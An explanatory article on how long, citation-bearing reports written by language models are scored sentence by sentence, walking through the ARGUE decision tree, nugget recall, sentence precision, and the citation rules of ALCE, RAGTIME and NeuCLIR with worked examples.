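# Scoring citations sentence by sentence in long generated reports: which sentences to reward, penalise or ignore

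## What it means to score a cited report sentence by sentence

Sentence-level citation scoring evaluates long reports that a language model writes from documents. The evaluator splits a report into sentences, checks each one against the documents it cites, and rewards it, penalises it or leaves it out of the score. The evaluator then combines these results into a score for the report, and ranks systems by their scores across many reports. The method exists because readers want to check what such reports claim, and a fluent report with a citation after every sentence may still contain claims that its sources do not support.

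### The request, the collection and the citation

A report-writing system usually turns the user's request into search queries, retrieves documents and passes them to a language model, which writes the text and attaches the references. "Deep research" agents search repeatedly, reading the results and identifying what is still missing each time, before they write several pages with citations (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 2026).

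Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, define a report as a text written to meet a stated need for information by finding relevant documents, conveying their content and citing them. They acknowledge that this definition is better suited to reports that give an analyst information than to reports that offer new analysis, since no document can be cited to support a new idea. Their framework, ARGUE, scores sentences using a tree of yes/no questions. Two tracks of TREC, the yearly evaluation campaign run by the US standards institute NIST, have based their report scoring on it.

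A report request is much longer than a search query and specifies what the report must contain, who is asking and why, and limits such as a maximum length. In an example from *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026), an archaeologist leading an expedition in South America wants the theories about how and why the Incas built Machu Picchu, in at most 2,000 characters. Who is asking matters to the scoring, so for eleven of the track's problem statements the assessors wrote two different backgrounds, so that the same instructions could call for two different reports.

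The collection is the fixed set of documents that a report may cite. The RAGTIME collection holds just over a million news stories in each of Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. With a fixed collection, every system works from the same material, and assessors can record which documents contain which answers. Commercial research agents cite the live web, where pages change or disappear and the evaluator has to fetch each cited page.

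A citation links one sentence to one document, so a sentence with three references has three citations, and the evaluator can judge each separately. *Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025), a program that answers ARGUE's questions with a language model, treats a citation as supporting only the sentence that contains it. In ordinary prose, though, one reference at the end of a paragraph often covers everything before it. The parser in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), built for web research reports, also credits such a reference to the uncited sentences before it. The same report can have many uncited sentences under one convention and hardly any under the other.

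### Support and truth

A document supports a sentence if a reader can verify the sentence from the document. Support is full if the reader can verify everything in the sentence, partial if they can verify only some of it, and absent if they can verify none of it.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a test in which a person puts "according to this source" in front of the sentence and asks whether an ordinary listener would agree. In one example, the source paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out" passes because a reader can work out his age from the two dates, even though it isn't in the paragraph.

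A sentence can pass the test without being true, because the test only checks whether the cited source supports it. If the sentence about Harrison's age cited a page about the Beatles' films with no dates on it, the sentence would still be true but would have no support. Now suppose the cited paragraph misprinted his birth year as 1945. A report that gave his age as 23 would then be wrong, even though the source fully supported it.

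Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures. Mayfield and colleagues assume that the documents in the collection are truthful, and they count even true information as hallucination (a model's invention) if the collection does not contain it. This strict rule is reasonable because an assessor can usually settle support by reading one document, whereas settling truth may take an expert or an open-ended search. The drawback is that a system can score as well by faithfully repeating a bad source as by repeating a good one.

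Some evaluators look beyond the cited page. The verification step in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts with that page and then, if necessary, searches elsewhere for evidence on the claim, which brings it closer to a check of truth. A measure's name is a poor guide to whether it covers support or truth. For example, the "Fact Check" score that Onweller and colleagues use measures support, because it compares a claim only with the page it cites.

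### Nuggets, precision, recall and averages

Checking support can reveal faults in what a report contains, but not omissions. To find those, the evaluator needs a separate list of nuggets, which are questions the report should answer, each with its accepted answers and the documents that contain them.

In an example from Mayfield and colleagues, a Hollywood reporter asks about the highest-grossing films, and one nugget asks when *Avengers: Endgame* took the record. A report earns credit for answering "2019" if it cites any of seven documents, but for "July 20, 2019" it must cite one particular document. Mayfield and colleagues stress that nuggets are an assessor's opinion about what matters, so another assessor might have drawn up a different list. In RAGTIME's main task, the lists averaged 16 questions per request.

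Recall is the share of the information the evaluator wanted that the report provides. If the evaluator's list has 16 nuggets and the report answers 12 of them correctly with supporting citations, its nugget recall, or nugget coverage, is 12/16 = 0.75.

Sentence precision measures how much of what a report delivers is sound. It is the number of sentences the evaluator rewards divided by the number it rewards or penalises. If the evaluator rewards 18 sentences and penalises 2, precision is 18/20 = 0.9. Ignored sentences don't count, so the result is the same whether the report has 20 sentences or 30.

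Neither precision nor recall is much use alone, because a system could reach perfect recall by returning the entire collection, or perfect precision by writing a single sentence that is easy to support.

An evaluator can average scores across several reports in two ways. Suppose one report has 9 sound sentences out of 10 and another has 1 out of 2. The macro-average is the mean of the two reports' scores, (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. The micro-average pools the sentences from both reports, which gives 10/12, or about 0.83. A macro-average gives a short report as much weight as a long one, and Lawrie and colleagues use it across the RAGTIME requests.

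### Where the parts came from

Nugget scoring is the oldest of these ideas. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) described a pilot in which assessors listed the facts that belonged in an answer to a question such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" and marked the vital ones. The other listed facts neither raised nor lowered a system's score, an early precedent for ignoring some sentences. Precision was harder to measure because the assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in a response, so Voorhees used the response's length as a crude substitute. ARGUE counts sentences instead. *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) weighted each fact by the number of human-written summaries that contained it. Rashkin and colleagues introduced their attribution test in 2021. In 2023 the ALCE benchmark scored citations automatically, and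 *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that four commercial systems generated. ARGUE combined nuggets and citations in 2024.

Researchers use different names for roughly the same measure, the share of sentences whose citations support them. Liu and colleagues call it citation recall, Walden and colleagues call it sentence precision, and the RAGTIME organisers call it sentence support, which is the least confusing of the three.

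### Why one grade is not enough

A single mark for the whole report would be simpler to give, but it would blend faults that vary independently. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on whether the links in their reports worked, whether the linked page was on the right topic, and whether it backed the claim. GPT-5.4 scored 100%, 93.7% and 47.7%. These average to a respectable grade of about 80%, even though more than half of the citations failed to back the claim, the check that matters most to a reader.

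A ranking by content can also be nearly unrelated to a ranking by citation quality. Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, in *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, built several automatic judges for RAGTIME reports and compared their rankings with reference rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. A judge that marked reports against a five-item checklist of content scored 0.67 against the ranking by nugget coverage and −0.05 against the ranking by citation support. The exact values deserve little weight because the reference rankings on this data came mostly from a program, with few human judgments.

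Even a score for citations alone is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a check of deep research systems that found citation accuracy between 78% and 94%. Onweller and colleagues found a range of 39% to 77% for the leading models. The systems and questions differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap, if any, comes from the scoring rules.

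Suppose a town councillor asks for a short report on when and why the Harwick footbridge closed, what the repair will cost and how long it will take. The collection contains four news stories, and the system returns five sentences.

| Sentence in the report | Story cited | What the collection contains |
|---|---|---|
| This report covers the closure and repair of the Harwick footbridge. | None | Nothing to check |
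| Inspectors closed the bridge on 3 March after finding rust in two cables. | Story A | Story A has the same date and cause |
| The repair will cost £600,000. | Story B | Story B has an estimate of £400,000 |
| The work will take eight months. | None | Story C has the same figure |
| The bridge's designer also built the town's railway station. | Story D | Story D has the same fact |

The four nuggets in the councillor's request are the date, the cause, the cost and the duration. The report earns credit for the date and the cause, which it gives in one sentence. It earns none for the cost, which is wrong, or for the duration, which is right but has no citation, so its nugget recall is 2/4 = 0.5. Sentence precision depends on how the evaluator answers three questions.

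Scoring a sentence means checking whether the source supports it. The source does for the closing date but not for the cost. Real cases are often less clear, because one document may support only half of a sentence, or two documents may support it only when combined.

An uncited sentence has to be checked for whether it needed a source. The opening line makes no claim that anyone would want to look up. The line about eight months does, and although it is true, the councillor can't tell that from the report. Evaluators often decide this first. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), an evaluation of research agents, classifies each sampled sentence by whether it needs a citation and discards those that do not.

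Scorers also have to decide how to treat accurate, properly cited sentences that nobody asked for. The fact about the railway station is one example, since it is no use to someone deciding about a repair. Such sentences are not always padding, though. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) explains that assessors in an earlier TREC track had a label for sentences with crucial information that their own list of questions had missed.

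These decisions affect much of a typical report. In RAGTIME, assessors compared 24,399 sentences with the nuggets, and only 9,485 (39%) mentioned one. The other 61% answered no question on the list, and their effect on the score depended on the scoring rule.

In the footbridge report, suppose the evaluator ignores the opening line, rewards the sentence about the closure, and penalises the sentences with the wrong cost and the uncited duration. If it rewards the sentence about the railway station, precision is 2/4 = 0.5. If it penalises that sentence, precision is 1/4 = 0.25. ARGUE ignores the sentence, so precision is 1/3 ≈ 0.33.

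## The decision tree that sorts sentences into rewarded, penalised and ignored

ARGUE sorts sentences with eight yes/no questions. The answers lead each sentence to one of eight numbered outcomes, and every outcome has a sign: plus for a reward, minus for a penalty and zero for a sentence left out of the score. Mayfield and colleagues don't regard the rules as hard and fast, but they expect them to be adequate for many evaluations. An evaluator can work through the questions in this order:

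| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| A. Does the sentence have a citation? | Go to B | Go to E |
| B. Does the cited document support the sentence? | Go to C | Outcome 1: penalise |
| C. Does the document contain an answer to a nugget? | Go to D | Outcome 2: ignore |
| D. Does the sentence give that answer? | Outcome 3: reward | Outcome 2: ignore |
| E. Does the sentence claim that the collection lacks some information? | Go to F | Go to G |
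| F. Did the assessor make that gap a nugget? | Outcome 8: reward | Outcome 7: penalise |
| G. Does the sentence need a citation? | Go to H | Outcome 4: ignore |
| H. Is this the first time the report makes the claim? | Outcome 5: penalise | Outcome 6: ignore |

The five sentences of the footbridge report cover outcomes 1 to 5. To illustrate the other three, suppose the councillor had also asked who will pay for the repair, a detail missing from all four stories, and the system had written three more sentences.

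| Sentence | Citation | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair will cost £600,000. | Story B, which has £400,000 | 1 | Penalise |
| The bridge's designer also built the town's railway station. | Story D, which has the same fact | 2 | Ignore |
| Inspectors closed the bridge on 3 March after finding rust in two cables. | Story A, which has the same date and cause | 3 | Reward |
| This report covers the closure and repair of the Harwick footbridge. | None | 4 | Ignore |
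| The work will take eight months. | None | 5 | Penalise |
| The repair should be finished eight months after it starts. | None | 6 | Ignore |
| None of the stories mentions any injuries. | None | 7 | Penalise |
| None of the stories reveals who will pay. | None | 8 | Reward |

The evaluator rewards two sentences and penalises three, so precision is 2/5 = 0.4.

### Sentences with a citation

A sentence is penalised if its citation fails the support check, whatever the sentence is about. If the sentence about the railway station had cited Story A, which doesn't mention the station, it would have been penalised even though nobody had asked about the station. Under Outcome 2, an off-request sentence avoids a penalty only if its citation supports it, because another assessor might have wanted the information.

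To earn a reward, a sentence must also answer a nugget and cite a document that the assessor has linked to that answer. The assessor's list of documents therefore has to be nearly complete. If the assessor overlooks a document that contains the answer, a sentence that cites it gets outcome 2. The report is not penalised, but it loses the reward and the nugget. Mayfield and colleagues do not require an assessor to think of every possible nugget, but they want the assessor to find all the answers to the nuggets on the list.

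### Sentences without a citation

An uncited sentence is harmless if it makes no claim that needs a source. Mayfield and colleagues give three examples: introductions, background that reflects the request, and summaries of sentences that have their own citations. All three fall under outcome 4.

When a claim needs a citation and has none, the evaluator penalises it only the first time it occurs. That first occurrence is outcome 5, and any repeat is outcome 6. Mayfield and colleagues' written principles deal with the two outcomes together and call for a penalty on the first occurrence. Their worked example confirms this by leaving all four of its outcome 6 sentences out of the score.

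The rule stops one fault from counting several times, but it also leaves a repeated claim unpenalised when neither it nor the original has a source. In the footbridge report, the councillor reads twice that the repair will take eight months and finds no source either time, yet the report is penalised for only one sentence.

How much outcome 5 matters depends on the system. In NIST's results for one RAGTIME run (a system's full set of reports), only one sentence out of 872 lacked a needed citation at the first mention of its claim, compared with 77 sentences in another run on the same nuggets. In the second run, 94% of citations supported their sentences, against 82% in the first. The missing citations help explain why the second run's sentence support was lower than its citation support, at 87%, since citation support leaves out uncited sentences.

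### Claims that something is missing

Some sentences can't have a citation because they claim that the collection lacks something. For example, if a report says that none of four stories mentions who will pay, citing one story can't show that the other three don't mention it. To check the claim directly, the evaluator would have to search the whole collection.

ARGUE avoids that search by having the assessor decide in advance which gaps count. When a request explicitly asks for something the collection does not contain, the assessor can write a nugget for it, which Walden and colleagues describe as a question with an empty set of answers. ARGUE rewards a report that points out the gap (outcome 8) and penalises any other claim of absence (outcome 7).

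A claim of absence is different from an ordinary negative fact. If a report states the negative fact "The council has not decided who will pay" and cites a story that reports this, the evaluator checks the sentence against the story, as it would any other cited claim.

The penalty is hard to defend in a case like the sentence about injuries. Suppose the sentence is true and the four stories contain nothing about injuries. The councillor may well find it useful, but it counts against the report because the assessor didn't anticipate it. Leaving it out would have avoided the penalty. By contrast, the evaluator merely ignores a supported fact that the assessor didn't anticipate.

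Evaluators have some reason to be stricter about claims of absence, because a system that searches badly will find nothing and can then report that there is nothing to find, leaving the reader no citation to check. Still, evaluators who want systems to be frank about gaps could ignore unanticipated claims of absence instead of penalising them.

Absence nuggets also fit awkwardly with the rest of the framework. Mayfield and colleagues define a nugget as a question with at least one answer in the collection, and they count it towards recall only if the report supports the answer with a citation. On a literal reading, a correct claim of absence can raise precision but never recall. If an evaluator uses absence nuggets, no report can reach a recall of 1.0 unless the evaluator makes an exception for them or leaves them out of the recall calculation.

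Such gaps are common. For the 2024 NeuCLIR track, assessors wrote nearly 14 nugget questions per request. On average, 3.45 of them had no answer in the Persian collection, 2.57 had none in the Chinese and 0.86 had none in the Russian. A report received no credit for stating that an answer was missing, because Lawrie and colleagues rewarded only sentences with a supported answer to a nugget question.

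### From outcomes to precision

Let n1 be the number of sentences with outcome 1, n2 the number with outcome 2, and so on. The signs in the tree then give this formula:

precision = (n3 + n8) / (n1 + n3 + n5 + n7 + n8)

Mayfield and colleagues' definition in words is looser. The denominator is the number of sentences in the report, minus those that need no citation and those that properly cite information outside the nuggets. The numerator is the number of sentences with accurate citations, plus "any sentences specified by the evaluation that correctly bear no citation".

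That last phrase lets an evaluator credit sentences that correctly have no citation, whereas the flowchart leaves them out of the score. Adding them to the numerator alone could push precision above 1. In Mayfield and colleagues' worked example, a report on record-breaking films, five sentences are rewarded and five need no citation, so precision would be (5 + 5)/5 = 2. Adding them to the denominator too would keep precision from exceeding 1, but a system with some penalised sentences could then raise its score by writing more introductions and summaries.

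The phrase makes more sense if it refers to correct claims of absence, which the flowchart rewards even though they have no document to cite. The only remaining problem would then be that "accurate citations" literally includes off-request sentences, which the denominator leaves out. Mayfield and colleagues exclude those sentences from the numerator in their worked example, as the formula above does.

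### The film report

The request comes from a Hollywood reporter who wants to know when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each held the box-office record, and what the studios did to bring audiences back. The assessor wrote five nuggets:

1. When did *Avatar* first become the highest-grossing film? (2010)
2. When did *Avengers: Endgame* take the record? (2019)
3. What did the studio do to *Avengers: Endgame* to get it there? (Added footage)
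4. When did *Avatar* retake the record? (2021)
5. What event put *Avatar* back on top? (Its re-release in China)

The system's report has 16 sentences, given here in shortened form with Mayfield and colleagues' outcomes.

| No. | Content of the sentence | Citation | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both films are among the highest-grossing in history | None | 4 | Ignore |
| 2 | *Endgame* overtook *Avatar*, with revenue of $2.787 billion | D12 | 2 | Ignore |
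| 3 | The official announcement of this came in July 2019 | D13 | 3 (nugget 2) | Reward |
| 4 | Marvel used several strategies to bring audiences back | None | 4 | Ignore |
| 5 | One strategy was a re-release with additional content | None | 6 | Ignore |
| 6 | Marvel's president confirmed plans for a re-release with unseen footage | D101 | 2 | Ignore |
| 7 | The new version had extra scenes after the credits | D14 | 3 (nugget 3) | Reward |
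| 8 | The aim was to attract both new and existing audiences | None | 6 | Ignore |
| 9 | *Avatar* also came back to reclaim its position | None | 4 | Ignore |
| 10 | *Avatar* returned to Chinese cinemas and took $8 million in a day | D2 | 3 (nugget 5) | Reward |
| 11 | The Chinese re-release put *Avatar* back on top | D1 | 3 (nugget 5) | Reward |
| 12 | The pandemic had delayed other films and created the opening for the re-release | D2 | 3 (nugget 5) | Reward |
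| 13 | Both films held the record at different times | None | 4 | Ignore |
| 14 | Marvel re-released *Endgame* with extra content to sell tickets | None | 6 | Ignore |
| 15 | *Avatar* took advantage of the delays to new releases | None | 6 | Ignore |
| 16 | These moves aimed to raise revenue and secure the films' status | None | 4 | Ignore |

Five of the 16 sentences are rewarded and none is penalised. The other 11 are ignored because two have sound citations but no nugget, five need no citation and four are repeats. Precision is 5/(16 − 11) = 1.0.

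Recall is lower because sentences 10, 11 and 12 all answer the same nugget. Each sentence counts towards precision, but the nugget counts only once towards recall. The report answers nuggets 2, 3 and 5, so its recall is 3/5 = 0.6.

Mayfield and colleagues say there are no penalties because no sentence has outcome 1 or 7. They leave out outcome 5 here, which also carries a penalty under their principles, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic because they didn't assign outcome 5 to any sentence.

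### Sentence 5 and what counts as a repeat

Perhaps they should have assigned it to sentence 5, which introduces the re-release of *Avengers: Endgame* with additional content and has no citation. They excused that sentence as a repeat under outcome 6, but none of the four sentences before it mentions a re-release. The sources for the claim come only afterwards, in sentences 6 and 7.

If the evaluator applies the principle as written, sentence 5 gets outcome 5 because it is the first occurrence of a claim that needs a source. Precision falls to 5/6, or about 0.83, so the report loses its perfect score.

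There are two ways to defend the lenient result. One is to treat the sentence as an introduction to the two that follow, which would make it outcome 4. Mayfield and colleagues treat sentence 9 this way, although it too makes a factual claim before the sentences that support it. The other is to test whether a source for the claim appears nearby, instead of whether the claim has appeared before. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* takes this approach. Its instructions to the judging model have one class for uncited sentences whose supporting citation is in the same section or paragraph, and another for those whose citation is in an earlier one. A citation in the next sentence can count if it clearly covers the claim.

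The nearby-source test seems better for readers, since someone who doubts sentence 5 will find a source by reading on. But it requires the evaluator to read the sentence in context. An evaluator who looked only at earlier sentences would have to penalise sentence 5.

The choice between outcomes 4 and 6 can be just as arguable, but it does not affect the score. Sentences 13 and 14 both restate earlier material near the end of the report. Mayfield and colleagues put sentence 13 under outcome 4 and sentence 14 under outcome 6, and ignore both. Evaluators need to take more care over whether a sentence is a first occurrence, because that determines whether it is penalised.

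### A perfect score with 11 of 16 sentences left out

A precision of 1.0 means that the evaluator found nothing to penalise. In the film report, it means that all seven sentences with a citation passed the support check, including the two that answer no nugget.

Readers can learn much less from the precision score about the other nine sentences, which cite nothing, because the tree never requires the evaluator to compare them with a document. According to sentence 4, Marvel used several strategies to bring audiences back, but the report describes only one, the re-release with extra footage. If Marvel used no others, the sentence is false, but precision is still 1.0.

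The score is also based on only five rewarded sentences. If one of them had failed its support check, precision would have dropped to 0.8. In a report with 50 rewarded sentences and no penalties, one such failure would have lowered it only to 0.98. A precision score is therefore much easier to interpret when the evaluator also reports how many sentences were used to calculate it.

Perfect precision also doesn't mean that the reporter got what they asked for. The request explicitly asked for dates, yet the report gives only one of the three on the assessor's list and omits both of *Avatar*'s. The same combination of high precision and modest recall appeared at NeuCLIR in 2024, where the best runs scored close to 0.9 on the main ARGUE measure while the best nugget recall was below 0.5. Neither number measures the quality of the writing. The last four sentences of the film report mostly repeat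 what came before, but Mayfield and colleagues leave it to other measures to assess whether a report is well put together.

The film report's mix of ignored sentences isn't typical. Five of its 16 sentences (31%) neither have nor need a citation. In the RAGTIME run with 872 sentences, NIST found that 806 had or needed one, leaving 66 (8%) that didn't. ARGUE's original rule may still ignore many sentences in such a run, because most of the sentences that RAGTIME's assessors examined answered no nugget. In modern reports, ignored sentences are more likely to be properly cited ones that don't address the request than introductions and summaries.

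### What the framework leaves to the evaluator

Walden and colleagues point out that ARGUE doesn't specify how large its rewards and penalties should be. At NeuCLIR, Lawrie and colleagues gave a rewarded sentence 1 and a penalised sentence 0, so a citation that didn't support its sentence scored the same as a missing one. An evaluator who thinks such a citation is worse could use points instead. With one point for each reward, one off for most penalties and two off for a citation that doesn't support its sentence, the eight footbridge sentences would total 2 − 2 − 1 − 1 = −2. But a points total has no upper limit, so a long report can outscore a short one just by containing more rewarded sentences.

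The evaluator also has to decide who or what writes the nuggets. Mayfield and colleagues want people to write them, so that the evaluation doesn't favour systems whose output resembles that of a particular model. RAGTIME's assessors wrote them for the main task, but in an earlier dry run language models wrote the questions from passages that assessors had highlighted. The dry run averaged 146 questions per request, compared with 16 in the main task. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes a method for generating the questions and answers automatically.

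The choice of nuggets affects precision as well as recall, because a new nugget can turn an ignored sentence into a rewarded one. In the original five-sentence footbridge report, adding a question about the designer's other work would raise precision from 1/3 to 2/4 and recall from 2/4 to 3/5, even though the report stays the same.

Evaluators can also disagree about which documents are relevant. Walden and colleagues treat a document as relevant if it contains an answer to a nugget. At NeuCLIR, Lawrie and colleagues compared this definition with the relevance labels that assessors had given for the track's search tasks. In the Chinese data, assessors had labelled 372 of the 541 documents that contained a nugget "non-relevant". Citation relevance scores under the two definitions still had a correlation of 0.9, so the disagreement hardly affected comparisons between systems. It would matter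 more to someone using the tree to find out what was wrong with a particular sentence.

A sentence with several citations can have more than one outcome if one document supports it and another doesn't. Mayfield and colleagues suggest treating citations for the same nugget as one, or averaging over sentences or over citations. For RAGTIME, Lawrie and colleagues applied a stricter rule, counting a sentence as supported only if every document it cited fully supported it.

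Mayfield and colleagues use sentences as the unit of text for convenience, but allow smaller segments. They also want the system that writes the report to mark the segment boundaries, because automatic splitting is imperfect. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped to develop ARGUE or Auto-ARGUE, argue in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* that sentences are too coarse a unit. When a sentence makes several claims and only one lacks support, the whole sentence fails, which favours reports written in unnaturally short sentences. For example, "The repair will cost £400,000 and take eight months", with a citation to Story B, would earn a single penalty, because Story B gives the cost but not the duration. Two sentences, each citing Story B, would earn one reward and one penalty for the same information.

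## Splitting the report and checking that each source supports its sentence

Someone has to split the report into sentences before an evaluator can apply ARGUE's questions. Precision is a ratio of sentence counts, so splitting the same text differently can change the score.

### Who marks the sentences

Mayfield and colleagues have the system that writes the report split it into sentences. A program that splits text at full stops might cut "The repair will cost approx. £400,000" in two and leave a fragment with no citation, which the evaluator could then penalise. They also want the organisers to issue guidelines on splitting, since a system that sets the sentence boundaries also determines how many sentences count in the score.

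The reports from DFKI, a German research centre that took part in RAGTIME 2025, are an extreme example. In Lawrie and colleagues' statistics, they averaged 1.00 sentence, 50 citations and more than 10,700 characters. The University of Amsterdam's reports for the same long requests averaged 47 sentences in about 8,200 characters. At that rate, a DFKI report would have had about 62 sentences, so the team presumably submitted ordinary prose as a single block without marking the sentence boundaries.

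When a report is a single sentence, its sentence support can only be 0 or 1. RAGTIME requires every cited document to support the whole sentence, so a DFKI report could score 1 only if each of its documents supported all 10,700 characters. Judging the documents together would hardly help, because a single unsupported detail would still make the score 0. Organisers could avoid the problem by setting a maximum sentence length and splitting anything longer themselves.

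Evaluators of commercial research agents have to split the reports themselves, because they can't ask the agents to mark their sentences. Onweller and colleagues' parser first maps the report's formatting to recognise numbered references, footnotes and links as citations, then divides the text into sentences. It doesn't use a language model, so it should split the same report the same way every time.

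*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the ALCE benchmark, also splits answers into sentences, except when a question asks for a list, such as the films an actor has appeared in. Each list item then counts as a separate statement, so the system loses credit for one wrong film instead of the whole list.

### One sentence, several claims

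Ordinary sentences can contain several claims too. Suppose a report has ten sentences with three claims each, and its sources support 25 of the 30 claims. About 83% of the claims are supported, but the share of fully supported sentences depends on where the five unsupported claims fall. It is 50% if they are in five different sentences and 80% if they are all in two.

Longer sentences are also more likely to fail. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a sentence with three claims passes about 73% of the time (0.9³). Two systems with the same error rate per claim can therefore get different scores because one writes longer sentences.

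Scoring by claim also has problems, because extracting the claims can introduce errors before any citation is checked. Gao and colleagues had a language model break reference answers into short claims, then inspected 120 of them and found that 112 were relevant and faithful to the answer. The other 7% were not. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but they can still divide the same sentence more or less finely. "Inspectors closed the bridge on 3 March after finding rust in two cables" could be two claims (the date and the cause) or five. Dividing supported sentences more finely than unsupported ones raises the score.

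Small pieces of text also lose their context. "It will take eight months" means little to a judge who can't see what "it" refers to. Whole sentences can have the same problem. At NeuCLIR in 2024, Lawrie and colleagues showed assessors each sentence on its own but let them open the full report when needed.

An evaluator can use both units, as ARGUE does with its nuggets and sentences. *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for answering questions about images, breaks each reference answer into an average of 4.3 facts to measure how much a new answer covers. It then checks the new answer's citations sentence by sentence.

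Scoring whole sentences is a reasonable way to rank systems that write sentences of similar length, and it takes much less work than scoring individual claims. Scoring individual claims shows more about what a system gets wrong.

### Full, partial and no support

Once the report has been split into sentences, the evaluator compares each one with its source. A sentence can closely match the source's wording and still contradict it. For example, "The repair will cost £600,000" is almost identical to a source sentence that gives £400,000. Mayfield and colleagues mention similarity of meaning as the simplest automatic check and entailment as a more accurate one. A text entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the sentence.

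Assessors at NeuCLIR and RAGTIME rated support as full, partial or none. For example, support is partial if a sentence gives the repair's cost and duration but cites only Story B, which gives the cost but not the duration.

Evaluators disagree about how much credit to give partial support. In RAGTIME it received none, because the label doesn't record which part of the sentence lacks support. Song and colleagues give 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.

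Giving credit for partial support can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems each write ten sentences. The first has six with full support and four with none, while the second has four with full support and six with partial support. Without credit for partial support, the first system wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With half credit, the second wins by 0.7 to 0.6.

Half credit for partly supported sentences is crude because a sentence with one invented detail out of ten scores the same as one with nine invented details. Giving no credit is also crude, since it treats both sentences as complete fabrications. No credit is safer for a reader who will act on the report, because the unsupported detail may be the one that matters. A developer may prefer half credit because it registers an improvement from no support to partial support. If evaluators publish the shares of sentences with full, partial and no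 support, readers and developers can each apply their own rule.

The partial label also covers two faults. Story B might omit the duration or give it as six months. Either way, a reader can verify only the cost, but in the second case the source also contradicts the report. An evaluator who wants to know how often reports misstate their sources needs a separate label for contradictions.

Partial support has been difficult to judge automatically. In 2023, Gao and colleagues knew of no model that could recognise it and got poor results from prompting ChatGPT, so ALCE's automatic score is yes or no. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) tested existing automatic metrics on all three levels and found none consistently best. Song and colleagues now use GPT-4.1 to assign the three levels.

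### Several citations on one sentence

When a sentence cites more than one document, the evaluator can judge the documents together or separately. ALCE judges them together. Let s be the sentence and C the set of passages it cites, and let φ(text, s) be 1 if the text entails the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The sentence is supported if:

C is not empty, and φ(C, s) = 1

Here φ(C, s) is the entailment model's yes/no result for sentence s when it reads all the cited passages joined into one text. Gao and colleagues call the average of these results "citation recall", which corresponds to sentence support.

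On its own, this rule would let a system add useless citations at no cost, so ALCE also tests each citation. A citation c is "irrelevant" if both of these conditions hold:

(a) φ(c, s) = 0

(b) φ(C∖{c}, s) = 1

In ALCE, a citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. A citation earns credit if the sentence is supported and the citation isn't irrelevant. ALCE's "citation precision" is the share of citations that earn credit.

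Martin and colleagues describe this test using only condition (b), but without condition (a), two passages that each supported the whole sentence would both count as irrelevant, because either could be removed. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow such duplicates, since readers may welcome a second source for an important claim, such as medical advice.

RAGTIME judges the documents separately. In the same notation, a sentence is supported if:

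C is not empty, and φ(c, s) = 1 for every c in C

Suppose the footbridge report says "The repair will cost £400,000 and take eight months" and cites Stories B and C. Story B gives the cost and Story C gives the duration. Together they support the whole sentence, so it passes ALCE's rule. Neither citation is irrelevant, because removing either story would leave part of the sentence unsupported. The sentence fails RAGTIME's rule because each story supports only half of it.

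The table adds other combinations. Story A covers only the closure. Suppose the collection also contains Story E, which gives the cost and the duration, and Story F, which repeats the cost. The fourth column shows Song and colleagues' measure of citation precision, which averages the support each document gives on its own.

| Stories cited | ALCE: sentence supported? | ALCE: citations credited | MAVIS: average per citation | RAGTIME: sentence supported? |
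|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | Yes | 2 of 2 | 0.5 | No |
| A, B and C | Yes | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | No |
| B, C and F | Yes | 1 of 3 | 0.5 | No |
| E | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B and E | Yes | 1 of 2 | 0.75 | No |

The third row shows a flaw in ALCE's test. Stories B and F both give the cost, so the evaluator can remove either one without losing support, and the test counts both as irrelevant. But removing both would leave the cost unsupported. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) raises this objection and proposes a definition of citation precision that doesn't penalise such overlaps.

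Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Human judges agreed with only 66.1% of the automatic test's "irrelevant" labels, which the paper attributes to the model's inability to detect partial support. The paper also describes a rule that Liu and colleagues used with human annotators in 2023. A citation that supports only part of a sentence earns credit if all the citations together support the whole sentence and no single one does so alone. Under that rule, all three citations in the third row earn credit. In the last row, Story B still earns none, because Story E supports the whole sentence by itself.

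The last row is also a problem for RAGTIME. A sentence that cites only Story E passes, but if the system also cites Story B, which correctly confirms the cost, the sentence fails. If each citation independently has an 80% chance of fully supporting its sentence, a sentence with three citations passes only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the time, so the safest strategy is to cite one document per sentence.

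Many systems cited roughly one source per sentence. In the short RAGTIME reports, three teams (GenAIus, IDACCS and ncsu-las) averaged exactly one citation per sentence, and the two rules give the same result for a sentence with one citation. The team from Central South University averaged more than three, so judging each citation separately could lower its score much more.

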